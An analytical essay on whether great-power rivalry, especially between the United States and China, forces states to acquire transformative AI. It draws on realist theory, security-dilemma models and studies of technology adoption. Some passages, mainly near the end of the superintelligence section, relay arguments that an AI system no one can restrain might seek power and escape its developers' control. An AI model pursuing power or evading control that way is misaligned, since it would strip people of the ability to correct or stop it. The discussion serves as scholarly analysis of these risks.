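# Whether great-power competition over transformative AI constrains what states do

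## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

Realism is a family of theories in international relations that explains what states do by their power and insecurity. No government stands above states, so each has to look after itself. Many writers now apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence and argue that rival great powers will acquire control over transformative AI, whatever they have publicly promised. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and military power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If these writers are right, a government that relies on a rival's pledges about AI is making a serious mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that the United States could make the opposite mistake and provoke a race by believing it is already in one.

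Events in September 2026 seem at first to support the realists. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that on 14 September President Donald Trump described efforts to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to an American executive's call for a slowdown by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Eleven days later the two governments agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI, though neither meant to slow it. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also".

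The Chinese refusal was the softer of the two. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treats it as a plain no, but according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo told reporters on 15 September that China gives equal weight to development and security. The episode is also weaker evidence than it seems. Neither government had promised to hold anything back, so neither broke a promise. Two governments might talk about accidents while racing as hard as they can, or while each mainly pursues economic growth and pays the other little attention. Telling these cases apart requires a more exact version of the argument.

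### The argument in four premises

1. No authority stands above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements.
2. States in that position must seek power.
3. Transformative AI would confer great power on the state that controls it.
4. States cannot make promises to hold back from it credible.

Therefore a great power that can acquire transformative AI will acquire it, whatever it has promised. (A great power is a state with enough military and economic strength to hold its own against any other.)

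Scholars of international relations call the situation in premise 1 anarchy, meaning that states have no court above them with police to enforce its rulings. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and often live in peace for generations. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but a state whose treaty partner cheats can rely only on its own strength and its allies. Hardly anyone disputes this as a description.

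The step from there to premise 2 is far more contested. A state that arms itself for safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Scholars call this the security dilemma. But "must" could mean that a state that neglects its power will perish, or only that it takes a risk a prudent government would prefer to avoid. A government can still choose to take that risk.

Premise 3 depends on how capable AI becomes. Rendall and his co-authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they think its consequences could match or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work; they suggest it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming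 humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and estimates have since moved earlier. The largest prize they describe is a decisive advantage from superintelligence, which could let a state replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it leads. This would end the condition that, in realist theory, drives states to seek power.

The argument assumes that the state stays in control of what it builds. Control is lost if an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI might then end up dominant. A government that expected this would gain no safety by continuing to develop the AI, even under anarchy and against a hostile rival. Premise 3 is therefore about power that a state can use, which a very capable system might not provide.

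Official terms for AI in 2026 can be misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now calls the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the same dialogue, which the White House called a dialogue on SI and the Chinese State Council called a dialogue on AI. An American official who talks about SI may only mean something as ordinary as a chatbot.

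Premise 4 concerns public commitments, meaning treaties, declarations, policies or assurances in which a state says what it will or will not do. A government that signs today cannot bind the one that will be tempted to break the promise in ten years, and everyone knows this. This is the commitment problem. The usual remedy is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, so premise 4 in effect assumes that nobody can check promises about AI well enough to rely on them. Distrust makes the problem worse. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control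 of nuclear weapons. This shows that distrust does not prevent every commitment, but the agreement ruled out only one use of AI and did not limit what either side could build. Whether a commitment to forgo the technology itself could survive remains an open question.

The argument needs all of its premises. If a state could verify that its rival was holding back, it might be as safe holding back as racing, and its search for safety would no longer push it towards acquisition. If AI's military value turned out to be modest, or slow to arrive, the state could safely wait and watch. The conclusion also covers only states that "can acquire" the technology, so a state that goes without because it lacks the chips, the engineers or the money is not evidence about restraint.

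### Strong claim, weak claim, fatalism

People who accept the four premises often draw conclusions of very different strength. The strong claim is that competition leaves a great power no real choice, so it will acquire a transformative technology if it can, whatever it has promised. The weak claim is that competition makes restraint harder, so restraint is rarer and depends on particular conditions.

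The strong claim allows no exceptions, so one clear case of a great power holding back from a technology would refute it, provided that the state could have built the technology, expected to gain power from it, and faced a rival that might build it too. Defenders of the strong claim can reply to any such case that the technology must not have been worth much. Sometimes this will be true. But if the only evidence that a technology had little value is that a state gave it up, no case could ever count against the strong claim, and it would no longer be an empirical claim. The fair test is what officials believed the technology was worth when they made the decision.

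No single case can settle the weak claim, that restraint is hard but possible. Supporting it requires a pattern in which states hold back less often as rivalry intensifies, and those that do hold back share some circumstance that the others lack. Evidence that great powers give up capabilities just as readily during intense rivalry as outside it would count against the claim. Because nearly everything is hard but possible, governments can use the claim only once someone has specified the conditions under which states hold back.

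Both claims differ from fatalism, the view that technology develops by itself and that nobody decides whether it does. The Chinese foreign ministry came close to this view when it called the development of AI a general trend that cannot be stopped, according to РБК-Україна's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that relays NBC News. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, disagreed with it at a forum in Hong Kong. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he said that AI is an engineering system that humans build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Someone who rejects fatalism can still think that people are choosing well, and Gong did not ask for a slowdown either; he wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

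Realists and fatalists may both predict that AI will arrive on schedule, but they disagree about what would happen without a rival. On the strong claim, a government builds AI because another government might, so the pressure would ease if the other dropped out or if somebody could guarantee its restraint, whereas a fatalist expects that neither would make a difference.

### Why these two states, and why companies

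The United States and China matter most here because only they have a realistic prospect of building transformative AI, and because the gap between them is small. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, puts the United States ahead but China close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader with no close rival could slow down at little risk, and a state too far behind to catch up would gain little by speeding up. The pressure realists describe should therefore be greatest between close competitors, which makes this pair a hard test for restraint. The two may not both be racing for superintelligence, however, as Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear intent on it.

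In both countries, companies rather than governments build the leading systems. In the United States, these companies include Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects the differences between AI and nuclear weapons that critics of the comparison have raised, and two of them explain much of this. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, and actors outside government do much of the AI research. Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI model can have millions of private customers, so investors will pay for its development without an order from a defence ministry.

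A state has acquired transformative AI when it can direct how the AI is used, whether it built, bought, commandeered or stole the system. Hosting the firms that make it is not enough. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. The recommendation was only advice, but it shows that some people in Washington did not think private ownership was enough.

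It also follows that a company's restraint is not a state's restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late 2026 that his company had slowed its internal development even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The US government had not promised any such slowdown. Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

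### Four questions for every case

States have faced this choice before, over biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cryptography. The same four questions apply to each of those cases and to AI:

1. Was there a public commitment?
2. Did the state acquire the capability anyway?
3. Was rivalry the reason, or was it domestic interest, leaders or ideas?
4. What stopped those that stopped?

Commitments vary in strength, and a vague one is hard to break. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement. One minister's spoken account makes an understanding public in a weak sense, but a later government could deny the wording or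 the whole agreement, so it deserves much less weight than a ratified treaty. A state that builds something it never promised to forgo has broken no promise. Its decision to build may still support the idea that rivalry drives states to build, but it doesn't show how much promises constrain them.

Motive is the hardest to establish, since governments seldom act for one reason and tend to cite rivals whatever the reason is. Trump compared giving up AI to killing the hen that lays the golden eggs, and added that the United States must not let this happen or it would lose the race to Beijing. The first concern is a domestic economic interest, which he would presumably have had even without China as a rival. The Chinese government also presents AI as a tool for both economic growth and global power, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Speeches will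 not show which of these motives drove a policy. Better evidence comes from internal records, from whether the programme began or sped up when the rival's did, and from what the state did once the rival had dropped out or turned out never to have had a programme.

How useful a case of restraint is as evidence depends on why the state stopped. If its generals thought the weapon was useless, the state resisted no temptation by giving it up. The more useful cases are those where inspections of the other side or an ally's offer of protection led a state to give up something its generals wanted, because they are evidence about the conditions on which the weak claim depends.

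Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found that much of their usefulness does not depend on the two technologies being alike; learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The same is partly true for the argument here. If a great power once held back from a capability it valued, anarchy alone does not compel acquisition, and the strong claim fails as a general law. That would not show that states will hold back from AI, which may be more valuable and whose development may be harder to check.

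### Cases that nobody sees

The known cases are a biased sample of what states have done. A government that renounces a weapon and then builds it in secret is counted as a case of restraint until someone finds out, so every undiscovered breach makes the strong claim look weaker than it should.

Programmes that states never began cause the opposite error. A weapon that an official proposes and a committee turns down leaves at most a memorandum in a closed archive, while historians write about the weapons that states built. Anyone who reasons from those famous examples will conclude that states build whatever they can. A count of restraint should include only states that had both the means to build a weapon and some reason to want it. For the hydrogen bomb, this excludes most states, because they could not have built one.

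These errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either is, so we can't assume that they cancel out. It helps to start from the states that could have built a capability and ask what each did, rather than from the programmes that exist. The most trustworthy cases are those in which archives have opened, inspectors have gone in or insiders have talked. Little evidence of this kind is available for AI in 2026. Hatz records that critics of the nuclear comparison stress that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Rendall and his co-authors add that it can't be counted like planes or missiles. If no breach of a promise about AI has come to light, that is weak evidence that none has happened.

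## Whether the absence of a world government forces states to seek power

Realists disagree about why states seek power. Classical realists traced it to human nature: people want to dominate, so states do too. Structural realists trace it to anarchy, the absence of a world government, as a revision guide from Oxford University Press explains. The structural version is the one that matters for AI, because if the pressure comes from the situation, gentler leaders in Washington and Beijing would feel it too.

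According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, structural realists agree that states must look to their own security but disagree about whether states settle for enough power, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A state that satisfices could forgo transformative AI if it felt safe without it. The absence of a world government therefore forces states to pursue transformative AI only if they never feel they have enough power.

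### Waltz: enough power to be safe

Kenneth Waltz gave structural realism its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed only that states exist in anarchy, with no government above them, and that they want at least to survive. They therefore have to rely on their own efforts, which Waltz called self-help. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the others, they arm or form alliances against it. This tends to produce a balance of power, even if no state was aiming for one.

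Waltz thought that states care first about keeping their position, rather than taking all the power they can, because a state that reaches for dominance tends to unite the others against it. This response is called balancing. He later reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons, and saw little point in comparing the size of two countries' arsenals once each had a force that would survive a first strike. Applied to AI, this argument gives China a strong reason to respond to an American system that threatens it, but it gives neither country a general reason to build every system it can.

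Waltz was explaining patterns that recur across centuries, and he denied that his theory was a theory of any one country's foreign policy. John Ruggie, in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, quotes his description of structure as "a constraining and disposing force" on states. In a 1986 reply to critics, Waltz wrote that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. A government can resist the pressure and take the consequences, though over time competition may eliminate states that do so. His theory therefore can't show that a particular government must build superintelligence.

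### Mearsheimer: as much power as possible

John Mearsheimer drew a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). His theory, offensive realism, starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is the main goal of every great power.
5. Great powers are rational, in the sense that they think strategically about how to survive.

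Mearsheimer argues that these conditions together make even peaceful states behave aggressively, though none of them makes a state hostile. A state surrounded by others that could attack it, and whose intentions it cannot know, has reason to be afraid. It has nobody to call for help, so it looks after itself. The stronger it is, the less likely others are to attack. It can't work out how much strength will be enough in twenty years, so the safest course is to gain as much as it can, and ideally to become the only great power in the system. Gowan summarises the result in *A Calculus of Power*: a great power that fails to pursue hegemony rationally will eventually put its survival at risk.

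The assumption about intentions matters most to the argument. Mearsheimer argues that Waltz cannot explain security competition without it, because states that wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have nothing to fear. Some critics think even the full list of assumptions is insufficient. An essay published by E-International Relations argues that Mearsheimer never shows how states that seek only security become aggressive. Slenzok's *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* likewise finds that the assumptions, as stated, do not lead states to seek hegemony relentlessly.

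Mearsheimer could answer that even a small chance of a hostile neighbour justifies arming when a mistake could mean national destruction. This is a fair reply, but a state that doesn't know whether its rival is hostile also doesn't know whether its own build-up will make a cautious rival hostile. Whether arming is prudent depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do, and the five assumptions don't establish either.

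Even in Mearsheimer's theory, great powers do not take every chance to gain power. They consider the drawbacks, and wait when they expect to lose. He also thinks no state can realistically dominate the whole world without clear nuclear superiority over every other state, because it is so hard to project power across oceans. His theory is therefore compatible with a state passing up a technology that it expects to be useless or ruinous, but much less so with a state passing one up because it promised to.

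The Cold War partly supports Mearsheimer's theory. According to a Virginia Quarterly Review article on his book, each superpower had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union dissolved, more than either could have used. Two states that wanted only a secure deterrent would have stopped much earlier. But generals, weapons laboratories and manufacturers had their own reasons to want more warheads, so the totals alone can't establish how much of the excess came from anarchy. In *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), Glenn Snyder calls the theory a major advance but complains that Mearsheimer gives too little attention to domestic politics and international institutions.

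### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

John Herz, who named the security dilemma in 1950, saw that it could bring states into conflict even when none of them wanted it. Neighbours can't be sure that a state is arming only to protect itself, and once they arm in response, the first state has more reason to be afraid.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of this spiral depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

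The advantage matters because it affects whether two states can both be safe at once. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a common measure of it, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that a defender spends. Call this ratio *r*. Suppose two states spend *A* and *B* on forces that can both attack and defend. The first is safe if *rA* > *B*, and the second if *rB* > *A*. Both conditions can hold only if *r* is greater than 1.

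If an attacker needs *r* times the defender's spending to win, *r* determines whether each state must respond to the other's increases. If *r* is 3 and each state spends 100, each can hold off an attacker that spends almost 300, so neither needs to respond to a small increase by the other. If *r* is 0.5, a state whose rival spends 100 must spend more than 200 to be safe. The rival then needs to spend more than 400, and spending keeps rising with no natural limit.

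Being able to tell weapons apart changes the result, because states that want only safety can then buy purely defensive forces and see that others have done the same. Even if attack is cheap, a neighbour without attacking forces is no immediate danger. Jervis's two questions give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations** | Doubly dangerous: each state's search for safety threatens the others, and striking first pays | A security dilemma exists, but states can often be safe at the same time |
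| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's preparations give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful |

AI probably creates one of the worlds in the top row, at least for now. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for intruders to exploit. From the outside, a data centre looks much the same whether scientists are using it to design medicines or weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about who is ahead, and go to war with each side expecting to win.

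It is uncertain whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence relies. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Offence–defence theorists have usually held that mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender, but AI could improve both.

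AI may favor attack in some cases and defense in others. Blagden argues that the offense-defense balance depends on the mission and the geography as well as the technology. AI might make it easier to break into a power grid and harder to land an army on a defended coast. A government would then be in two of Jervis's worlds at once, and how threatened it felt would depend on which kind of attack worried it most.

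States' beliefs about how well an attack would work matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European general staffs expected attack to win quickly and planned accordingly. They discovered their mistake only after going to war, when machine guns and trenches stopped their advances. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about AI: fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

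Another limit of Jervis's table is that it compares ways of using forces, while the argument about AI is mostly about who acquires a capability first. If the first state to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else, even a purely defensive state would need to be first, and its rivals would gain very little from being able to tell its motives from an aggressor's. If other states can catch up before the leader can use its advantage, AI is a more ordinary military technology and the table applies fairly well.

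### Restraint as self-help

Charles Glaser drew on Jervis's work to develop a more hopeful realism. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95), he accepted anarchy and self-help but denied that they generally lead to competition. This is a form of defensive realism, which holds that states usually gain more safety by preserving a balance of power than by trying to overturn it.

Glaser compares the risks of limiting arms with the risks of racing. A state that limits its arms may be cheated and fall behind. A state that races may lose, or it may win and be no safer because its rival now feels threatened enough to take more chances. Racing also gives the rival a reason to think that the state wants more than security. Which set of risks is larger depends on the military technology and on what the two sides already believe about each other, not on anarchy, which is present in either case. Where the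 risks of racing are greater, even a selfish state with no trust in international law should prefer an arms agreement. For AI, the comparison should also include the risk that a hurried developer loses control of its own system.

Offensive realists doubt that states can show each other that they are peaceful. Blagden gives two reasons. Aggressors have a strong incentive to look harmless, so looking harmless proves nothing. Governments can also use defensive forces to attack if their aims change. This second problem seems worse for AI than for most weapons. A state with coastal forts needs years to build an invasion fleet, whereas the owner of a data centre can repurpose the same chips within days.

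Blagden takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with offensive realists that a defensive posture does not reliably show good intentions. But he also agrees with defensive realists that the balance between attack and defence matters, because a state that wants to be rid of a rival will still hold off if it expects to lose too much by attacking. If he is right, AI that favoured defenders would make war between the United States and China less likely without making either trust the other. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers want developers to favour such defensive forms of AI, though how far this could shift the balance is still an open question.

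Some signals are harder to fake. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would give up something an aggressor would want to keep. Sharing safety research, which Rendall and colleagues recommend, is a weaker signal because the government gives up less. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American government planning to attack might have done the same, since it would not have wanted a rogue Soviet officer to start the war either. The gesture therefore revealed little about American intentions, but it did make an accident less likely.

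Glaser's reply shows that anarchy alone does not require states to race. It is much less useful for predicting what states will do, because he was mainly working out what a rational state should do. The superpowers' arsenals suggest that real states often act differently, and a defensive realist has to attribute the difference to bad information, domestic lobbies or poor judgement.

### When one side gains more

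Two states may fail to sign an agreement that would benefit both. Waltz argued that under self-help a state asks who will gain more, because a partner that gains more may later use those gains against it. Scholars call this the problem of relative gains.

Joseph Grieco put it in a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). If a state gains *V* from an agreement and its partner gains *W*, the agreement is worth

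*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to the state, where *k* measures how much it worries about the gap. Suppose a deal brings one country 4 and the other 6. If the first country's *k* is 1, the deal is worth 2 to it, and it signs. If its *k* is 3, the deal is worth −2, and it refuses a deal that would have made it better off. With equal gains the last term vanishes and even a very suspicious state will sign, which is why negotiators spend so much effort on making concessions look balanced.

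Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter, making *k* large, when a state could use its extra share to attack successfully. They matter little when war would be too destructive to be worthwhile for anyone. This returns to Jervis's question about attack and defence. Duncan Snidal argued in the same year that concern about relative gains fades as the number of states grows, because a loss to one partner is less important when there are many others. This effect offers little reassurance in a contest with two leading competitors.

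American chip policy fits a high *k* poorly. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government worried mainly about Chinese gains would be unlikely to let China buy the hardware that makes them possible. Supporters of the sales might say that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which would be a different kind of relative gain. Even so, the policy shows that officials facing the same rival under the same anarchy can disagree about what relative advantage requires.

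States may be willing to share some AI safety research but not all of it. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so each should be willing to share methods for keeping such systems under control. This is true of methods that only prevent disasters. But a method that also makes a system more obedient makes it more useful to the military that owns it, and a government with a high *k* might keep that method to itself.

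### Why Britain does not fear American nuclear weapons

Britain does not prepare for an American nuclear attack, even though all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions hold for Britain and the United States. The United States could destroy Britain within an hour, no higher authority would stop it, and no British government can be certain what an American president will want in twenty years. Yet Britain even draws the missiles for its nuclear submarines from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

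Alexander Wendt, arguing against structural realism, observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because of what the governments have come to expect from each other. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that self-help is not built into anarchy. Two strangers who meet with no police nearby do not yet have a reason to be enemies. Each makes a gesture, the other interprets it, and over many exchanges they learn to treat each other as threats or as partners. In a later book, Wendt described three cultures that can develop under anarchy. States may see each other as enemies, who fight without limit; as rivals, who compete but accept each other's right to exist; or as friends, who settle disputes without force.

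Canada, like Britain, does not fear American warheads, even though it has no nuclear weapons and shares a very long border with the United States. A realist might say Britain is unafraid because its own nuclear weapons can deter an American attack, but that would not explain Canada. When Trump talked in 2025 of making Canada the fifty-first state, Canadians were alarmed about tariffs and sovereignty.

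Weakness alone does not explain why Britain relies on American goodwill, because North Korea and Cuba are also weak and did not do the same. A common enemy explains more, since Britain and the United States both feared the Soviet Union and each was stronger with the other's help. But the British did not start to worry about American missiles when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Waltz predicted in 1993 that NATO, the alliance that binds the two countries, had only years left, but it still exists more than thirty years later.

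The best realist answer is that intentions can change, as they have before between Britain and the United States. Around 1930 the US military had a plan, War Plan Red, for fighting the British Empire. In 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, the United States used financial pressure to make Britain, its ally, withdraw. A cautious British government might reasonably want some insurance against a future president.

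This answer weakens the case for realism, though. If Britain and the United States could move from war plans to shared missiles within a generation while anarchy stayed the same, something other than anarchy explains the difference. And a state that insures itself against a remote possibility behaves differently from one that seeks all the power it can get. So the Anglo-American case counts against the premise that anarchy forces states to seek power, at least as a rule for all states at all times.

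The relationship between Britain and the United States is weak evidence that the United States and China could come to trust each other. Britain and the United States had a common language, two world wars on the same side and decades of military cooperation. The American and Chinese governments have long been suspicious of each other, and they would be trying to overcome that while AI was changing quickly. Wendt did not think that governments can choose a friendlier culture whenever they like. States that treat each other as enemies behave in ways that confirm each other's fears, and a leader who breaks the pattern first may put their country at risk.

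### Realism applied to superintelligence

Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 chapter on offensive realism, AI and global hegemony is the most direct application of Mearsheimer's theory to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the idea that the first state to reach superintelligence could end anarchy by ruling the rest.

This possibility gives states a stronger motive to compete than Mearsheimer's original theory does. In his theory, oceans and nuclear deterrence normally keep great powers from dominating the world, so they settle for dominating their own region. A technology that overcame both obstacles would make global hegemony possible, and a state that missed its chance might never get another. Waltz accepts in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory stops applying once the conditions it assumed have changed. In Tinnirello's account, the winner of the AI race would change those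 conditions, which gives every other state a strong reason to keep a rival from winning. This argument depends on how large an advantage AI would give, which offensive realism cannot determine.

Critics of the race argument dispute its description of China. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from a technology industry that benefits from it. They also worry that the story could make itself true, a concern Wendt would recognise. An offensive realist would answer that China would also keep quiet if it were bent on winning. The critics cannot rule this out, because their evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public. But if realists count both silence and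 open boasting as signs of a race, they cannot use China's conduct as evidence for their view either.

Realists' own reasoning creates another difficulty for those who want their government to win the race. Rendall and colleagues note that some arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble structural realism. These arguments hold that a system is more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it survives and has more resources. Someone who believes that states seek power because nobody can restrain them should expect much the same from a superintelligence that nobody can restrain. A government that built one to stop fearing other states could then face a new security dilemma with its own machine.

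## Whether rivalry forces states to adopt new technology

A government that wants only to be safe may still have to keep up with its neighbours' technology. If they equip their armies with rifles and it keeps its bows, it becomes weaker relative to them. The argument about AI could therefore hold even if the objections to Mearsheimer's realism are correct. It requires only that competition forces states to adopt powerful technologies, whether or not they want power for its own sake.

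### Dafoe's theory of selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), calling it military-economic adaptationism. Some scholars had written about technology as if it drove history by itself, while their critics replied that every particular episode consists only of people making decisions based on their interests and ideas. Dafoe accepts that societies choose among technologies, but adds that their competitors may choose differently. A society that picks a less productive or less deadly way of living will have fewer resources when it meets one that picked a stronger way. Over long periods, mostly the competitive ways of living survive.

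In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled a critic's remark that technology only opens a door. He answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Competition could force states to adopt new technology in two ways. The first is elimination, in which stronger societies conquer or absorb the laggards, or take their resources, until mostly adopters are left. This works even if nobody understands what is happening. The second is imitation, in which a government sees how rivals could use a new technology against it and adopts the technology before anyone attacks. Dafoe compares imitation to testing in a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane.

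Rivalry could force states to adopt new technology through elimination or imitation, and the two routes need different evidence. Elimination requires that states disappear fairly often because they are technologically backward. Imitation requires that a government fear a threat, judge it correctly and be able to act on it.

Dafoe limits the theory in two ways that matter for AI. It explains broad patterns over long periods better than single decisions, much as the Moon explains the tides but not the ripples from a thrown stone. The pressure on states also varies with how much they compete, and he thinks military competition has declined greatly in modern times. Roland (2020), a historian of military technology, concludes in *Is military technology deterministic?* that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Both views can be true, because any one government can resist for a while even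 if the tendency holds over centuries.

Dafoe argues that rivalry eventually pressures every state to adopt new technology, but a government deciding about AI needs to know whether "eventually" means five years or two hundred.

### A test on two centuries of technology

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt technology faster when the world is more competitive. They begin with a model in which established domestic firms reward the government for blocking a new technology and consumers reward it for supporting one. The government chooses a level of support *s* between 0 and 1, and more support makes the country stronger if it faces a foreign challenge.

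A challenge comes with probability *p*, from an adversary whose strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*γ* and *γ*. Milner and Solstad measure competitiveness by *τ* = *p*/*γ*. The government then chooses the *s* that maximises

3*V*(*s*; *τ*) + *f*(*s*) + *c*(*s*)

where *V* is what the country can expect from foreign disputes, *f* is the firms' benefit from the technology, which falls as *s* rises, and *c* is the consumers' benefit, which grows. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. When *γ* is large, most adversaries are either too weak to be a threat or too strong to resist, so extra technology seldom changes the result. When *γ* is small, most are close to the country's own strength and a little more technology can be decisive. Government support therefore rises with *τ*.

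To test this, they used data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. This gave them more than 90,000 observations of how fast the amount of a technology per person was growing. They stopped counting a technology once it was outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear to be falling behind technologically.

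For the concentration of power, they used each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output and energy use. With *n* states, the index is

concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)]

Milner and Solstad measure competition between states with a score for how concentrated power is among them. The score is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. In a world of ten states where two hold half the power each, it is about 0.67. Milner and Solstad treat a lower score as a sign of more competition, and they find that periods with lower scores also had more wars and military disputes.

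Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of technology use from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over ten years, a country's use of a typical technology would grow by roughly half at the slower rate and by nearly three-quarters at the faster one. That is a large difference for an economy, but countries were adopting technology at both rates.

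To argue that competition caused states to adopt technology, Milner and Solstad tested which changed first. Past changes in the concentration of power helped to predict later changes in adoption, even after they accounted for past adoption, and the reverse was not true. This pattern, called Granger causality, establishes an order in time, but a third factor could produce the same order by affecting the distribution of power first and technology later. It is reassuring that the result held when they left each country's own resources out of the index, and that the link became about 20% stronger when they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

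For more than a quarter of a century, Swedish politicians refused to pay for the country's first railways, and private attempts to build them failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament met the following month. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and the state soon agreed to build them. Swedes had known for years that trains could move troops, so the change in policy came from the new urgency of defence. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

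The Swedish case is an example of the imitation route, though it doesn't quite fit the statistical pattern. The concentration index fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. A war between larger powers frightened the Swedes instead. Railways also cut freight rates by more than half, so politicians had a good economic reason to build them anyway.

### From railways to AI

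The study explains worldwide waves of adoption much better than it explains what a particular country does. The concentration of power alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the yearly pace of adoption worldwide, but all the factors in the main model together account for only about 9% of the variation for individual countries and technologies. The 40% figure also rests on fewer than 188 independent cases, although the data cover 188 years, because the distribution of power changes slowly and jumps after great wars.

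Any country with enough money could usually buy railways and telephones from foreigners, which is not true of the newest weapons. Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may apply less well to technologies such as missile guidance or the machines that make computer chips, because leading states try to keep these to themselves. AI depends on those chip-making machines. When few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to restrict a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. States might therefore face less pressure to adopt AI in a world dominated by two AI powers than in a world of many equals.

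A more basic problem is that the study is about adopting technology, whereas a race to superintelligence is about inventing it. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for their twenty technologies. Twenty inventions are too few to rule out a link, but the study is not evidence that rivalry will produce transformative AI.

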